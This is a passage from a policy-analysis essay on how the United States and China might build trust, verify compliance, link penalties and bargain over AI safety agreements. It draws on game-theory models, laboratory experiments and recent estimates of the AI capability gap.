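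Trustworthy pairs still cooperated much less than the model predicts. At the best size of first round, both players cooperated in the second round in only a little over 40 percent of these pairs. Even when the chance of a trustworthy partner was two in three, the rate peaked at 54 percent. When the chance was one in three, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time across the intermediate sizes. These results give little support to Kydd's claim that initial mistrust doesn't matter.

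Excessive pessimism seems to explain much of the shortfall. In situations where trustworthy players should have cooperated in the first round, they defected 43 percent of the time. In one such situation, cooperating would have earned an average of 91 cents and defecting 65 cents. Players who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated. A hawkish official might similarly see a rival keep a promise and hardly change his mind about the rival.

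In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) compared starting small with an all-or-nothing choice. In their experiment, 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz played a repeated game in which a sender decides how far to trust a receiver, and the receiver either returns the trust or keeps the money. In half the sessions, the sender could choose low, medium or high trust. In the other half, the only options were high trust or none.

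In the basic version of the game, human receivers returned low trust 59 percent of the time in the first round of a relationship, medium trust 29 percent of the time, and high trust 24 percent of the time. If everyone who would return high trust would also return low trust, then seeing a receiver return low trust should raise a sender's confidence that the same person would return high trust from 24 to about 40 percent. This is a rough estimate, because few senders offered high trust in the first round. It suggests that keeping a small promise is evidence that a person would keep a large one, but that most people who keep a small promise would still break a large one.

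Whether small steps helped overall depended on how risky it was to trust. Kartal and colleagues measured joint earnings on a scale where 0 means no trust at all and 1 means full cooperation throughout. In the basic game, where trust was fairly likely to pay off, players scored 0.46 when they had to choose all or nothing and 0.33 when they could take small steps. Many senders spent several rounds testing receivers they might as well have trusted from the start. In the riskiest version, where three of the eight receivers in each session were computers that always kept the money and trust earned the sender less, small steps raised the score from 0.01 to 0.13.

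For AI, this result supports starting with small steps on chips or training, where a betrayal would be damaging and neither government has much confidence in the other. It gives no reason to begin incident warnings with a pilot covering only a few kinds of accident. If two governments would lose little from a dishonest call, they might as well open the full warning line at once.

Some experiments test whether starting small leads to more cooperation later, without first separating trustworthy participants from untrustworthy ones. In a 2006 study, Andreoni and Samuelson had pairs of strangers play a prisoners' dilemma twice, with a fixed total at stake that a computer divided between the rounds. Joint earnings were highest when about one third of the total was at stake in the first round and the rest in the second.

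Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, then let players propose how to divide the stakes between rounds. In each round a player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The 66 new participants played anonymously and never met the same partner more than twice, so they had little chance to build a reputation. Among the 44 who played 20 games, 36 percent put the larger stake second in the early games and 54 percent did so by the end. Among the 22 who played 40 games, the share rose from 45 to 64 percent.

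The best division was about the same as before, but letting players choose it seemed to help. When the division was fairly even, players earned about 19 percent more in the later games if a player had chosen it than if the computer had. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that people learned something about their partners from the stakes they proposed. A government might also learn something when its rival proposes a first step on which cheating would have serious consequences, even before anyone signs. Still, the stakes in the successful second rounds were only about one and a half to two times those in the first, so these experiments don't support a jump from a hotline to a ceiling on training.

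Small steps can also help people who have no motive to cheat but fear that others will hold back. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied groups whose members earned an extra return only if every member contributed. Nikolov (2015), who registered the trial under the same title, reported a sample of 256 people at Renmin University in Beijing. Some groups faced a high stake for all twelve periods, some faced a low stake for six periods before moving straight to the high one, and others moved up to the high stake gradually over the first six periods.

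In the last period, 61 percent of the gradual groups succeeded, compared with 33 percent of those that started low and then jumped, and 17 percent of those that started high. Starting low was not enough without a gradual climb. When the experimenters mixed everyone into new groups, players from the gradual groups were at first 12 percentage points more likely to contribute than the other players. Their optimism faded when their new partners failed to contribute.

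This game resembles incident warnings or joint safety research more than limits on training, because no player gains by contributing nothing while the others contribute. In a related experiment that Ye and colleagues describe, the economist Roberto Weber found that groups coordinated better if they started small and slowly added members than if they started large. The finding would be useful if Washington and Beijing later invited other countries to join an agreement.

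*Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust* (Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues, 2008) reports mixed results for gradual steps. The study compared an investment game in which the stakes started small and rose against several alternatives, including a single large investment.

### From students to governments

None of these experiments involved states. Yoder and Haynes point out that experienced policymakers might reason better than undergraduates, which would make cooperation more common than in their data. Cooperation could also be less common, because officials answer to legislatures, generals and voters who may not have followed the evidence. The players also saw at once what their partners had done, whereas a government might not discover a secret training run for years.

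More basically, the players repeated the same kind of decision with more money at stake, whereas diplomats who start small usually move between different issues, from warnings to testing to chips. A state may be reliable on one issue and unreliable on another. Suppose a government that is trustworthy on warnings has a 0.7 probability of being trustworthy on training, and one that is untrustworthy on warnings has a lower probability. Even certainty about its conduct on warnings could not then raise trust on training above 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.75 in the earlier example. The best first step towards a training limit would therefore probably be a smaller training limit.

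The balance of power between the players did not shift during the experiments either. A player who was trustworthy in the first round had the same payoffs in the second, whereas a government that is content with an agreement while it is behind might want to break it after catching up. It might also have a new leader by then, so the fact that it kept a small agreement is at best evidence about what it wanted at the time.

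### Verification in place of trust

If small agreements provide so little trust, perhaps rivals should negotiate without it. Shortly before the US–China AI dialogue of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that serious talks about slowing the development of the most advanced AI require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. In its view, both governments only have to understand how dangerous it would be to lose control of such systems. The Center expects Beijing to care because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power.

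Xiao (2026), a Chinese supporter of cooperation, reaches a similar position for different reasons. She writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating. If she is right, an American proposal to build trust through small agreements may seem backwards to Beijing. She still recommends limited technical cooperation, to make miscalculation less likely.

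Shared interest can make trust unnecessary for some agreements. The threshold in Kydd's inequality is $S/(R+S)$, which is zero if a government loses nothing when the other side cheats. The Center's proposal that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control comes close to this case. The Center notes that the United States might want to publish some safety practices even if China did not reciprocate, because doing so would make Chinese models less likely to escape control.

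A slowdown is different, because a side that slowed down alone would lose ground. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as his reason for rejecting a pause in September 2026, saying that the Chinese would not pause. An argument based on Beijing's interests still depends on trust. In Kydd's model, trust is a belief about what the other side wants, so an American who expects China to keep to a slowdown because it fears rogue AI already trusts China in that sense, and could be wrong. The Center's claim is also limited to talks, which require far less confidence than a binding limit.

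Verification reduces the other part of the inequality, the loss from betrayal. In the example of the training ceiling, the United States would lose 12 if China cheated. Suppose inspectors had an 80 percent chance of catching a forbidden training run early, when the United States had lost only 2 and could resume its own training. The expected loss would fall to $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 4$, and the threshold would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. American officials whose trust was 0.5 could then accept the ceiling without an earlier agreement to reassure them. The risk of being caught might also deter some cheating.

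Verification therefore replaces much of the trust needed, but not all. With a 50 percent chance of early detection, the threshold would be 0.64, so trust of 0.5 would still be too low. Detection also has to come early enough to reduce the loss, and it would do little if the forbidden run produced a system that gave China a decisive advantage within weeks.

Small agreements could be more useful for developing verification than for revealing intentions. Two governments could start by allowing inspectors into one data centre each and testing whether they could detect a training run that the host had deliberately hidden. The result would show how well the method worked, whatever either side's motives. The same method could later help police limits in a larger agreement, so the result would be much better evidence about that agreement than a record of answered phone calls.

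Several of the modest steps the Center for American Progress proposed could support such work. It wanted the two sides to define what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, a phrase from Chinese state television. Inspectors could hardly check a limit that the two governments defined differently. The center also proposed a regular working group to explore a Chinese suggestion of joint testing.

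A warning line, through which officials could ask for an explanation and get one quickly, could help with false alarms. If honest conduct set off one alarm every ten years on average, and each alarm ended the agreement, a limit that both sides kept would have only about a 59 percent chance of surviving five years ($0.9^5$). With a warning line, the two sides could keep sensitive monitoring without abandoning the agreement at every alarm.

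Unlike answered phone calls, trial inspections would teach a government that intends to cheat later where inspectors look and what they miss. The two sides could reduce this risk by testing on purpose-built sites and varying the methods, but a cheater would still learn something. Both sides would also have to reveal something about their chips and software, which they want to keep secret, so even a small step towards verification may be harder to agree on than the warning line that diplomats would naturally start with.

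## Whether linked penalties make agreements hold

When inspectors catch a breach, the other side still has to punish it. Enforcement linkage makes the punishment heavier by extending it to other issues. But one quarrel or mistake can then bring down several agreements.

### When an agreement enforces itself

Suppose two governments can keep an agreement going year after year, but any breach ends it for good. Let $c$ be what a government gains from each year of cooperation, and let $d$ be its one-off gain from cheating, meaning everything it gets in the year of the breach. After that it gets nothing. With a discount factor of $\delta$, lasting cooperation is worth $c + \delta c + \delta^2 c + \dots$ today, so the government keeps its word if

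$$\frac{c}{1-\delta} \ge d.$$

Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, uses the same condition in another form. He compares only the extra gain from cheating, beyond what cooperating would have brought that year, with the cooperation lost from the next year on.

With a discount factor of 0.8, lasting cooperation is worth five times its yearly value. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) Issue one has a $c$ of 2 and a $d$ of 5. Cooperation on it is worth 10, which is more than $d$, so an agreement holds. Issue two also has a $c$ of 2, but its $d$ is 13. Cooperation is again worth 10, which is less than $d$, so each government would cheat.

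If a breach on either issue ends cooperation on both, a government that plans to cheat on one might as well cheat on both, because it will lose both anyway. It would gain 5 + 13 = 18, but cooperation on both is worth 20, so both agreements hold. The 5 units of spare deterrence on issue one more than cover the shortfall of 3 on issue two.

The result is sensitive to the discount factor. Each cell in the table compares the value of cooperation with the gain from cheating.

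| Discount factor | Issue one alone | Issue two alone | Both linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.7 against 5, holds | 6.7 against 13, fails | 13.3 against 18, fails |
| 0.8 | 10 against 5, holds | 10 against 13, fails | 20 against 18, holds |
| 0.9 | 20 against 5, holds | 20 against 13, holds | 40 against 18, holds |

At a discount factor of 0.9, linking the issues is unnecessary, and at 0.7 it causes an agreement to fail that would have held alone. Linking helps only between about 0.78 and 0.85. Governments that know these values can avoid the damage at 0.7 by dropping the second issue, and Limão shows that governments free to punish across issues can sustain any cooperation they could sustain by treating the issues separately. But they may misjudge how much the other side cares about the future, especially if it secretly expects to win the AI race soon.

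The threat of ending a small agreement does little to deter breaches of a large one. Suppose a warning line is worth 0.2 a year and misusing it would yield 0.1. At a discount factor of 0.8, the line has 0.9 units of deterrence to spare, far less than the 3 that issue two needs. The threat to cut the line is also hard to believe, since the government that cuts it loses its own warnings. Limão's model assumes that governments carry out their threats. He acknowledges that after a breach they might prefer to renegotiate, which would typically leave them with less cooperation whether or not they had linked the issues.

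Withholding chip licences would be a stronger penalty, because they are worth a lot to China and the United States could stop issuing them without harming its own security. But that penalty would deter only China. To deter the United States, China would need something of its own to withhold, such as rare earth minerals.

### Why identical issues add nothing

The theory of linked penalties began with the study of firms. Two companies that compete in several markets can punish a price cut in one with price cuts in all of them, and economists had worried that this would help them collude. Bernheim and Whinston (1990) worked out when it does in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*.

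One of their results is that linking identical markets makes no difference. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, restates this for governments, saying that linkage adds nothing if the governments are alike, the issues are alike, and the payoff on one issue doesn't depend on the other. Linking two copies of issue two would double the value of cooperation from 10 to 20, but it would also double the temptation from 13 to 26, so cooperation would still fail. Two copies of issue one would hold even without linkage. Under these conditions, linking ten similar AI safety pledges would not make any of them more likely to hold.

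Linkage can help when the issues differ, as in the main example, and also when each side is tempted to cheat on a different issue. Suppose that at a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation on the first issue is worth 15 to A, which could gain 8 by cheating, while cooperation on the second is worth 10 and cheating would yield 13. For B the two issues are reversed. Separately, both agreements would fail because one party would cheat on each. If the agreements are linked, cooperating on both is worth 25 to each party and cheating on both would yield 21, so each party keeps both agreements. Limão cites an extreme case from Cesar and de Zeeuw, in which each country values only one of the two issues and neither agreement is possible alone. Exchange of concessions relies on the same difference in priorities, but here that difference keeps the bargain in force after it is signed.

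Evidence from markets is mixed. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) report in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* that most empirical studies find that firms charge more when they meet in several markets. They studied two firms that led the Israeli markets for both packaged hummus and instant coffee, and estimated that this contact could raise prices only slightly. One likely reason is that the firms lacked opposite strengths, such as one being favoured in hummus and the other in coffee. In a laboratory experiment that Limão describes, Phillips and Mason found that linking two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other.

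### What changes for treaties

Governments sometimes retaliate across issues. Limão gives the example of Ecuador, which won permission from the World Trade Organization to ignore its obligations on European intellectual property in response to the European Union's banana policy. The penalty was useful because Ecuador is a small country whose tariffs would hardly have hurt Europe.

Whether such penalties produce more cooperation overall depends partly on whether an agreement has more deterrence than it needs. Issue one had more than it needed because it was all or nothing. In Limão's model, governments choose how far to cut tariffs and how heavily to tax pollution, and in general they have already taken each agreement as far as they can enforce it. If the two policies don't affect each other, linking them only moves enforcement from one to the other. When tariffs are the easier policy to enforce,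 the governments get higher pollution taxes but somewhat higher tariffs. They can still be better off, because close to free trade a slightly higher tariff does little harm, and the enforcement it frees supports a higher pollution tax that does more good. But consumers of imported goods lose and may oppose the link.

Linkage creates new enforcement if cheating on one issue makes cheating on the other less attractive. A country that raises its tariff on a polluting product will make more of it at home, which worsens its own pollution and gives it less reason to cut its pollution tax. Under linkage, a country that cheats does both at once, so it gains less than the sum of what it would gain from doing each alone. Limão finds that this requires pollution that crosses borders, governments that care enough about it, and import-competing industries without much political power.

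Chips and training limits probably work the other way. Smuggled chips would make a secret training run more valuable, so a government might gain 22 by cheating on both, rather than 18. Cooperation worth 20 would then be too little to deter it. Spagnolo (2001) points out in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* that the parties have to deter cheating on both issues whether or not they link them, so separating chips from training would not remove the problem.

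Spagnolo concludes that a single grand agreement is usually best, at least when linking adds no complexity or bureaucracy. He makes an exception for issues handled by independent agencies. If one agency controls chips and another controls training, and they cannot coordinate their breaches, separation removes the most tempting way to cheat, which is to breach on both issues at once. The exception matters most when the issues have similar amounts of deterrence to spare, because linking them would then gain little. It seems to apply only weakly to the United States and China, where leaders can give orders to both agencies.

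Linkage is more powerful when one agreement is a backup for the other. Suppose two emergency channels are worth 5 a year together and either one alone is worth 4. Losing one channel reduces the total by 1, but losing both reduces it by 5, so a threat to cut both is 2.5 times as large as the two separate threats combined. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* makes a similar argument about firms that value each extra unit of profit less than the last. By linking markets, these firms can sustain collusion in all of them even when they couldn't sustain it in any one separately. Still, no government should want to enforce a chip deal by threatening to cut every emergency channel at once.

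Linking some issues adds no penalty for breaking an agreement. Conconi reports that Josh Ederington studied trade and environmental agreements when pollution stays inside each country, and found that linking them brought no benefit if a breach ended cooperation permanently. A breach harms the other country only through trade, which tariff penalties already cover. Domestic rules on chatbot privacy might be a similar case in AI, since China and the United States could add them to a treaty without giving either a stronger reason to comply.

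### False alarms

The calculations so far assume that an agreement ends only when somebody cheats. That is a poor assumption for AI agreements, which could also end because a government mistakes an autonomous agent's attack for a deliberate breach.

Suppose each of two agreements has a 5 percent chance each year of collapsing by mistake, independently of the other. Each then has a $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60, chance of surviving ten years on its own. If the two are separate, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.40^2 = 0.84$. If they are linked so that the collapse of either ends both, the chance that they survive is $0.95^{20}$, or 0.36.

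The chance of keeping both agreements is 0.36 whether or not they are linked. Separate agreements have a 0.48 chance of losing only one, and linkage removes that possibility. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, makes the same point about colluding firms.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects an agreement to collapse anyway has less reason to preserve it. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.8, linked agreements that survive each year with probability $0.95^2$ are worth

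$$\frac{4}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.95^2} \approx 14.4.$$

That is less than the 18 a government could gain by cheating, so the linked agreements no longer hold. An agreement on issue one alone would still hold, because the 8.3 at stake exceeds the 5 a government could gain by cheating. The link would work only if each agreement had less than about a 1.4 percent chance per year of collapsing by mistake, and few people would promise that for an agreement on AI.

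A more forgiving rule would punish across issues only when both agreements show signs of a breach in the same year. The probability of false alarms on both in the same year would be only 0.05², or one year in 400. But a government could then cheat on one issue and expect to escape linked punishment, because the other agreement would probably show no sign of a breach. Thomas finds that this kind of coordinated punishment can increase cooperation only if false alarms are common enough to make such cheating risky.

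Thomas also studied two markets, one where everybody can see what happens and one where they cannot. Linking them may add nothing, and if the second market is noisy enough, linking would only destabilise the first. A chip quota resembles the visible market, and a training ceiling resembles the noisy one. If any suspicion about training could stop chip deliveries, the governments might lose an exchange that was working well.

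Two governments could reduce this drawback while keeping the link. They could suspend cooperation for a fixed period instead of ending it, or require an explanation through the warning line before any penalty starts. A milder penalty deters less, so this would suit agreements whose penalties are stronger than they need to be to deter violations.

### Breaches that nobody sees

Linked agreements can also fail for the opposite reason, when cheating goes undetected. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.8 and no false alarms, suppose that issue two is a training ceiling and inspectors catch only half of all breaches. A government that cheats on training alone gets 13 from that issue and still receives its 2 from issue one that year. Half the time nobody notices and cooperation continues, which adds an expected present value of $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 8$. The total is 23, compared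 with 20 for keeping both promises.

A cheater does best to break both agreements when inspection is perfect, but only the one whose breaches are harder to detect when inspection is poor. Linking the penalties deters this selective cheating only if inspectors catch at least 69 percent of breaches. Inspectors could catch more by looking harder and treating more anomalies as evidence, but they would also raise more false alarms. Linkage can strengthen the penalty once verification works reasonably well, but it is a poor substitute for verification.

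### When circumstances change

Governments also leave agreements that nobody has broken. *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) presents an earlier version of the ringfencing model, in which each country learns after signing whether an agreement has turned out well or badly for it. Either country can then leave the agreement, in which case neither gets anything from it.

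Suppose each country has an 80 percent chance of a good result, worth 3, on each issue, and otherwise makes a loss. A separate agreement survives only if both countries get a good result, which has a 64 percent chance (0.8²). Under a linked agreement, a country with one good and one bad result will stay if the gain outweighs the loss.

| Loss from a bad result | Chance that the linked agreement survives | Value of linking to each country | Value of two separate agreements |
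|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 4.30 | 3.84 |
| 2.8 | 92% | 3.75 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.46 | 3.84 |

When the loss is 1, linkage makes the agreement firmer and more valuable, because a country disappointed on one issue stays for the benefits of the other. When the loss is 2.8, the agreement is just as firm, but the countries would do better with separate agreements because the harm from enduring bad results outweighs the benefit of keeping the partner in. When the loss is 4, a single bad result ends the whole agreement.

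Long and colleagues also find that linking works best when the issues are about equally likely to turn out well. This is a reason not to link a warning line, which both governments would probably be content to keep, to a training ceiling that either might come to regret.

A shock can also hit both countries at once. Stähler and Vaaßen (2025), in *Take one or more at a time?*, find that such common shocks make separate agreements relatively more attractive. For example, a sudden advance that made AI systems far more useful to armed forces could turn both governments against limits they had just signed.

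### Penalties for states that stay out

Linked penalties can also persuade states to join an agreement. Conconi explains why this participation linkage might work. Every country benefits from a cleaner atmosphere, including those that do nothing to protect it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. But members can withhold the benefits of trade from outsiders, so linking trade to environmental protection makes free riding less attractive.

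The Montreal Protocol of 1987 linked trade to the control of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade restrictions were not the only reason, because companies also developed substitutes and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

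Nordhaus's climate club would use a broader penalty. In his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*, members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution the goods caused. He simulated 15 regions with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially was stable. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 even the higher tariffs worked much less well. A training ceiling has a similar problem, since a modest penalty might secure modest limits but would be too weak for severe ones.

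A club also has to reach a certain size before its penalties persuade outsiders to join. Suppose joining costs a country 3 a year, and staying out loses it 0.5 a year for each member that refuses to trade with it. Outsiders would stay out of a club of five, which can impose a loss of only 2.5, but would join a club of seven, which can impose 3.5. Each new member then increases the loss to countries still outside.

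In AI, which countries joined would matter more than how many. If the United States, China and Taiwan all belonged to a club that sold advanced chips only to its members, an outsider would have almost nowhere to buy them. MIRI's draft treaty relies on this incentive to join. If only the United States and its allies belonged, China could sell chips to the countries they excluded. Its chips might be worse, but a government that objected to inspections could accept that. The United States and China therefore have to agree with each other before they can put much pressure on anyone else, and they would have to stop competing for customers.

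The penalty would at least fall on the countries that could break a training ceiling. A state without large data centres would lose little by staying out, but it could not easily break the ceiling either. A state that wanted to host huge training runs for foreign companies would need a steady supply of chips. The main weakness is that a member could stockpile chips and then leave.

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off a foreign customer within minutes, which makes access a convenient reward and a quick penalty. But a group of countries cannot withhold a model once its weights are published. Access would therefore influence third countries only while the best closed models were clearly better than the open ones.

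A club's penalties might also conflict with world trade rules. Limão cites the European Commission's concern that trade measures under environmental treaties could do so if members used them against countries that had not signed. A chip club might have a better defence because, as Conconi notes, the rules allow measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security. Excluded countries would probably dispute that defence if the club also withheld ordinary commercial AI services.

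Even a lawful penalty can reduce cooperation in the area where it is imposed. Long and colleagues mention an argument, which they trace to Carraro and Marchiori, that linking trade to emissions might bring more countries into the emissions agreement but leave fewer in the trade agreement. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) finds that requiring agreements to cover both trade and pollution helps only in some cases. If a group of countries made access to chips conditional on following AI safety rules, some governments might give up the chips rather than accept the rules.

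Countries may find a reward easier to accept than a penalty. The European Union gives vulnerable developing countries extra tariff reductions if they ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring, as Conconi describes. An AI club could leave existing chip sales alone and offer larger quotas, or cheap computing time in members' data centres, to countries that adopted its testing rules. The members would have to pay for these benefits, but they could stop supplying computing time as soon as a country broke the rules.

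## How a large capability lead changes the bargain

A reward or penalty can influence a government only if that government needs what the other side controls. Chinese AI companies need American chips and learn a lot from American models, so the United States has an advantage it could use in negotiations. American writers disagree about whether the United States should widen its lead before bargaining or bargain while it still has one.

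### Whether to widen the lead or use it now

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argued before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026 for widening it first. Now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, he thinks no effective safety agreement is possible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking its word. He sees three ways to change that:

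1. Washington could loosen its export controls and let China catch up, then hope that Beijing keeps any agreement and does not turn its new capabilities against the United States.
2. It could tighten the controls until the gap is wide and growing, which McGuire calls "maximum pressure".
3. It could keep the present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change Beijing's priorities.

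McGuire considers only the second responsible. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, because Chinese companies still depend on American computing power. He argues that China would then have reason to fear American models, so it would welcome talks that put even modest limits on them. It would also keep its promises, because it would expect the United States to detect a breach and retaliate. Until then, he would keep chips out of any safety talks. Anthropic also wants to protect the American advantage in computing. In a 2026 post, it describes a future in which the United States has done so by tightening controls further and disrupting distillation.

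Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, thinks the United States already has enough leverage. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published during the May summit, he says the 2024 Geneva talks failed because Washington lacked the leverage it has now. The advisers, strategists and laboratory directors he met in China complained about export controls, then asked to discuss risk management. He wanted the summit to produce one sentence acknowledging shared AI risk, and he wanted an official on each side to build coordination on weaponised and runaway AI. This coordination would continue whatever happened in the rest of the relationship, while the United States kept tightening its controls. Beall therefore combines leverage with issue separation, and does not propose offering chips in exchange for cooperation on safety.

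China Books Review's *Before parity* assumes that China will eventually match the United States, which gives Washington only a short time to shape the rules. The essay followed the limited release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. It proposes that when a model crosses a defined danger threshold, defenders should get time to catch up. Beijing would promise to show the same restraint if one of its own models moved ahead, and Washington would make deeper engagement depend on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace. A year earlier, Brundage and Werner (2025) argued in *America First Meets Safety First* that export controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI, so the United States should seek a deal before Beijing fully mobilises its industry.

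President Trump gave a simpler reason for holding back after the September 2026 summit. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. He put the lead at a year or more and said some people put it at two years.

### How large the lead is

Most public estimates of the American lead over China are lower than Trump's. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how many months later Chinese models reach the same level as American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, uses a similar method that includes some non-public tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking and only models with public weights, but both of the leading models it tested were Chinese.

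Two press reports compare scores instead of dates. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* relays a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also estimates how far behind China would be if it could not learn from American advances.

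| Source and measure | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests of the same model, as CAISI reads them | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| The Straits Times, LiveBench scores | October 2026 | 3 percent |
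| Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis scores | November 2026 | 65 points against 47 |
| ChinaTalk, general estimate | December 2026 | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 without learning from American advances |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest where the best American model scored 100. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for the best American model. A developer that reported only results like the first would seem nearly level with the best American model.

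Impressions of the AI race can change within a week. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had beaten the leading American models in a test of building web interfaces. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking. It didn't gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), McGuire puts the hacking gap at about six months, although the assessment gives no figure in months.

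Public tests also miss models that companies have not released. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu, says in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening, because American companies hold back many of their models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason. Six to nine months is probably a fair overall estimate for the end of 2026, but two governments could still disagree a lot about the size of the lead.

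A seven-month lead over China could last for years, and China has stayed roughly that far behind since 2023. The size of a lead doesn't determine how long it lasts, and even a large one can disappear quickly, for example if someone steals a model's weights.

### Better terms, but less to gain

In the Nash bargaining solution, a lead affects the outcome through the disagreement points, which are what each side would get without a deal. Suppose two governments have 10 units to divide. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented.) If they are level and each would get 2 without a deal, an agreement creates a joint gain of 6 and each ends up with 5. If one is far ahead and would get 6 without a deal, while the other would get 1, the joint gain is only 3. The leader ends up with 7.5 and the follower with 2.5.

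The leader gets a better deal but has less reason to sign it, because an agreement improves its position by 1.5, compared with 3 when the two were level. Real agreements also have drawbacks, such as letting foreign inspectors near secret technology. If these drawbacks took 2 units from each side, level rivals would still gain 1 each. But the leader and the follower would have 6 units to divide, less than the 7 they would have in total without an agreement, so they would not agree.

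Under McGuire's plan, a two-year gap might well make China eager for limits on American AI, but the United States would have to accept those limits just when it had least reason to. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the country needs before it can slow down. None had a clear answer. Judging from American policy, she concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and she worries that getting ahead first will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

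It is also unclear how tighter controls would give China a reason to sign. Beall wants to use American leverage, but he would tighten controls whatever Beijing agreed to. If China faces the same controls with or without an agreement, they don't make agreeing more attractive. Controls could still work in the way McGuire describes, by making China more afraid of American models, but only if the United States offered to limit those models in return.

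A large lead therefore encourages the leader to delay. If the leader does want a deal, linkage can help by increasing the joint gain. In the example with costs of 2 each, the two sides fall 1 unit short, so a second issue that added more than 1 unit of joint gain, perhaps assured supplies of rare earths, would make agreement possible again.

A lead that both sides expect to vanish gives less leverage than it seems to. Suppose they expect to be level next year and to split the 10 units equally then, and each values a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit now. Either side can get 5 units by waiting, worth 4.5 now, so the follower will refuse 2.5 today and the Nash solution is 5 each. The leader gains nothing from being ahead, except what it can do with its advantage during the year. This weakens the argument for using leverage before parity. The United States might still get a good warning line,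 which China would want anyway, but it would not get lasting limits on better terms.

Uncertainty about the size of the lead can prevent agreement. If Washington puts its disagreement point at 6 and Beijing, thinking itself nearly level, puts its own at 4.5, together they will demand at least 10.5 units when there are only 10. The gap between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's shows how such beliefs could arise. A separate agreement on shared tests could bring the two estimates closer before negotiators turn to harder issues, although neither side would want the tests to reveal its best methods.

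### Promises from a side that is pulling ahead

Even a generous offer is no use if the follower expects the leader to withdraw it later. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why states fight when a peaceful division could leave both better off. One of its explanations is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, which can arise when power is shifting, because a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its new power. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops this second explanation and shows that if power shifts far enough and fast enough, bargaining can break down even when both sides know everything relevant.

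Suppose two governments have 1 unit to divide in each of ten periods. The follower could fight now, perhaps by sabotaging data centres, and secure 0.4 of every period at a one-off cost of 0.15. That would be worth

$$10 \times 0.4 - 0.15 = 3.85.$$

If the follower waits, the leader will pull so far ahead that the follower can claim only 0.1 of each later period. The leader might promise more, but it will have no reason to pay once the follower is weak. The most it can credibly offer is the whole unit now and 0.1 in each of the nine later periods:

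$$1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9.$$

The follower does better by fighting. It would accept a permanent share of 0.4, worth 4, if it could rely on the leader to keep providing it. If fighting reduced the leader's payoff by 0.15 too, the leader would also prefer that deal, since it would get 6 instead of 5.85. They fight because the leader has no way to commit to maintaining the follower's share.

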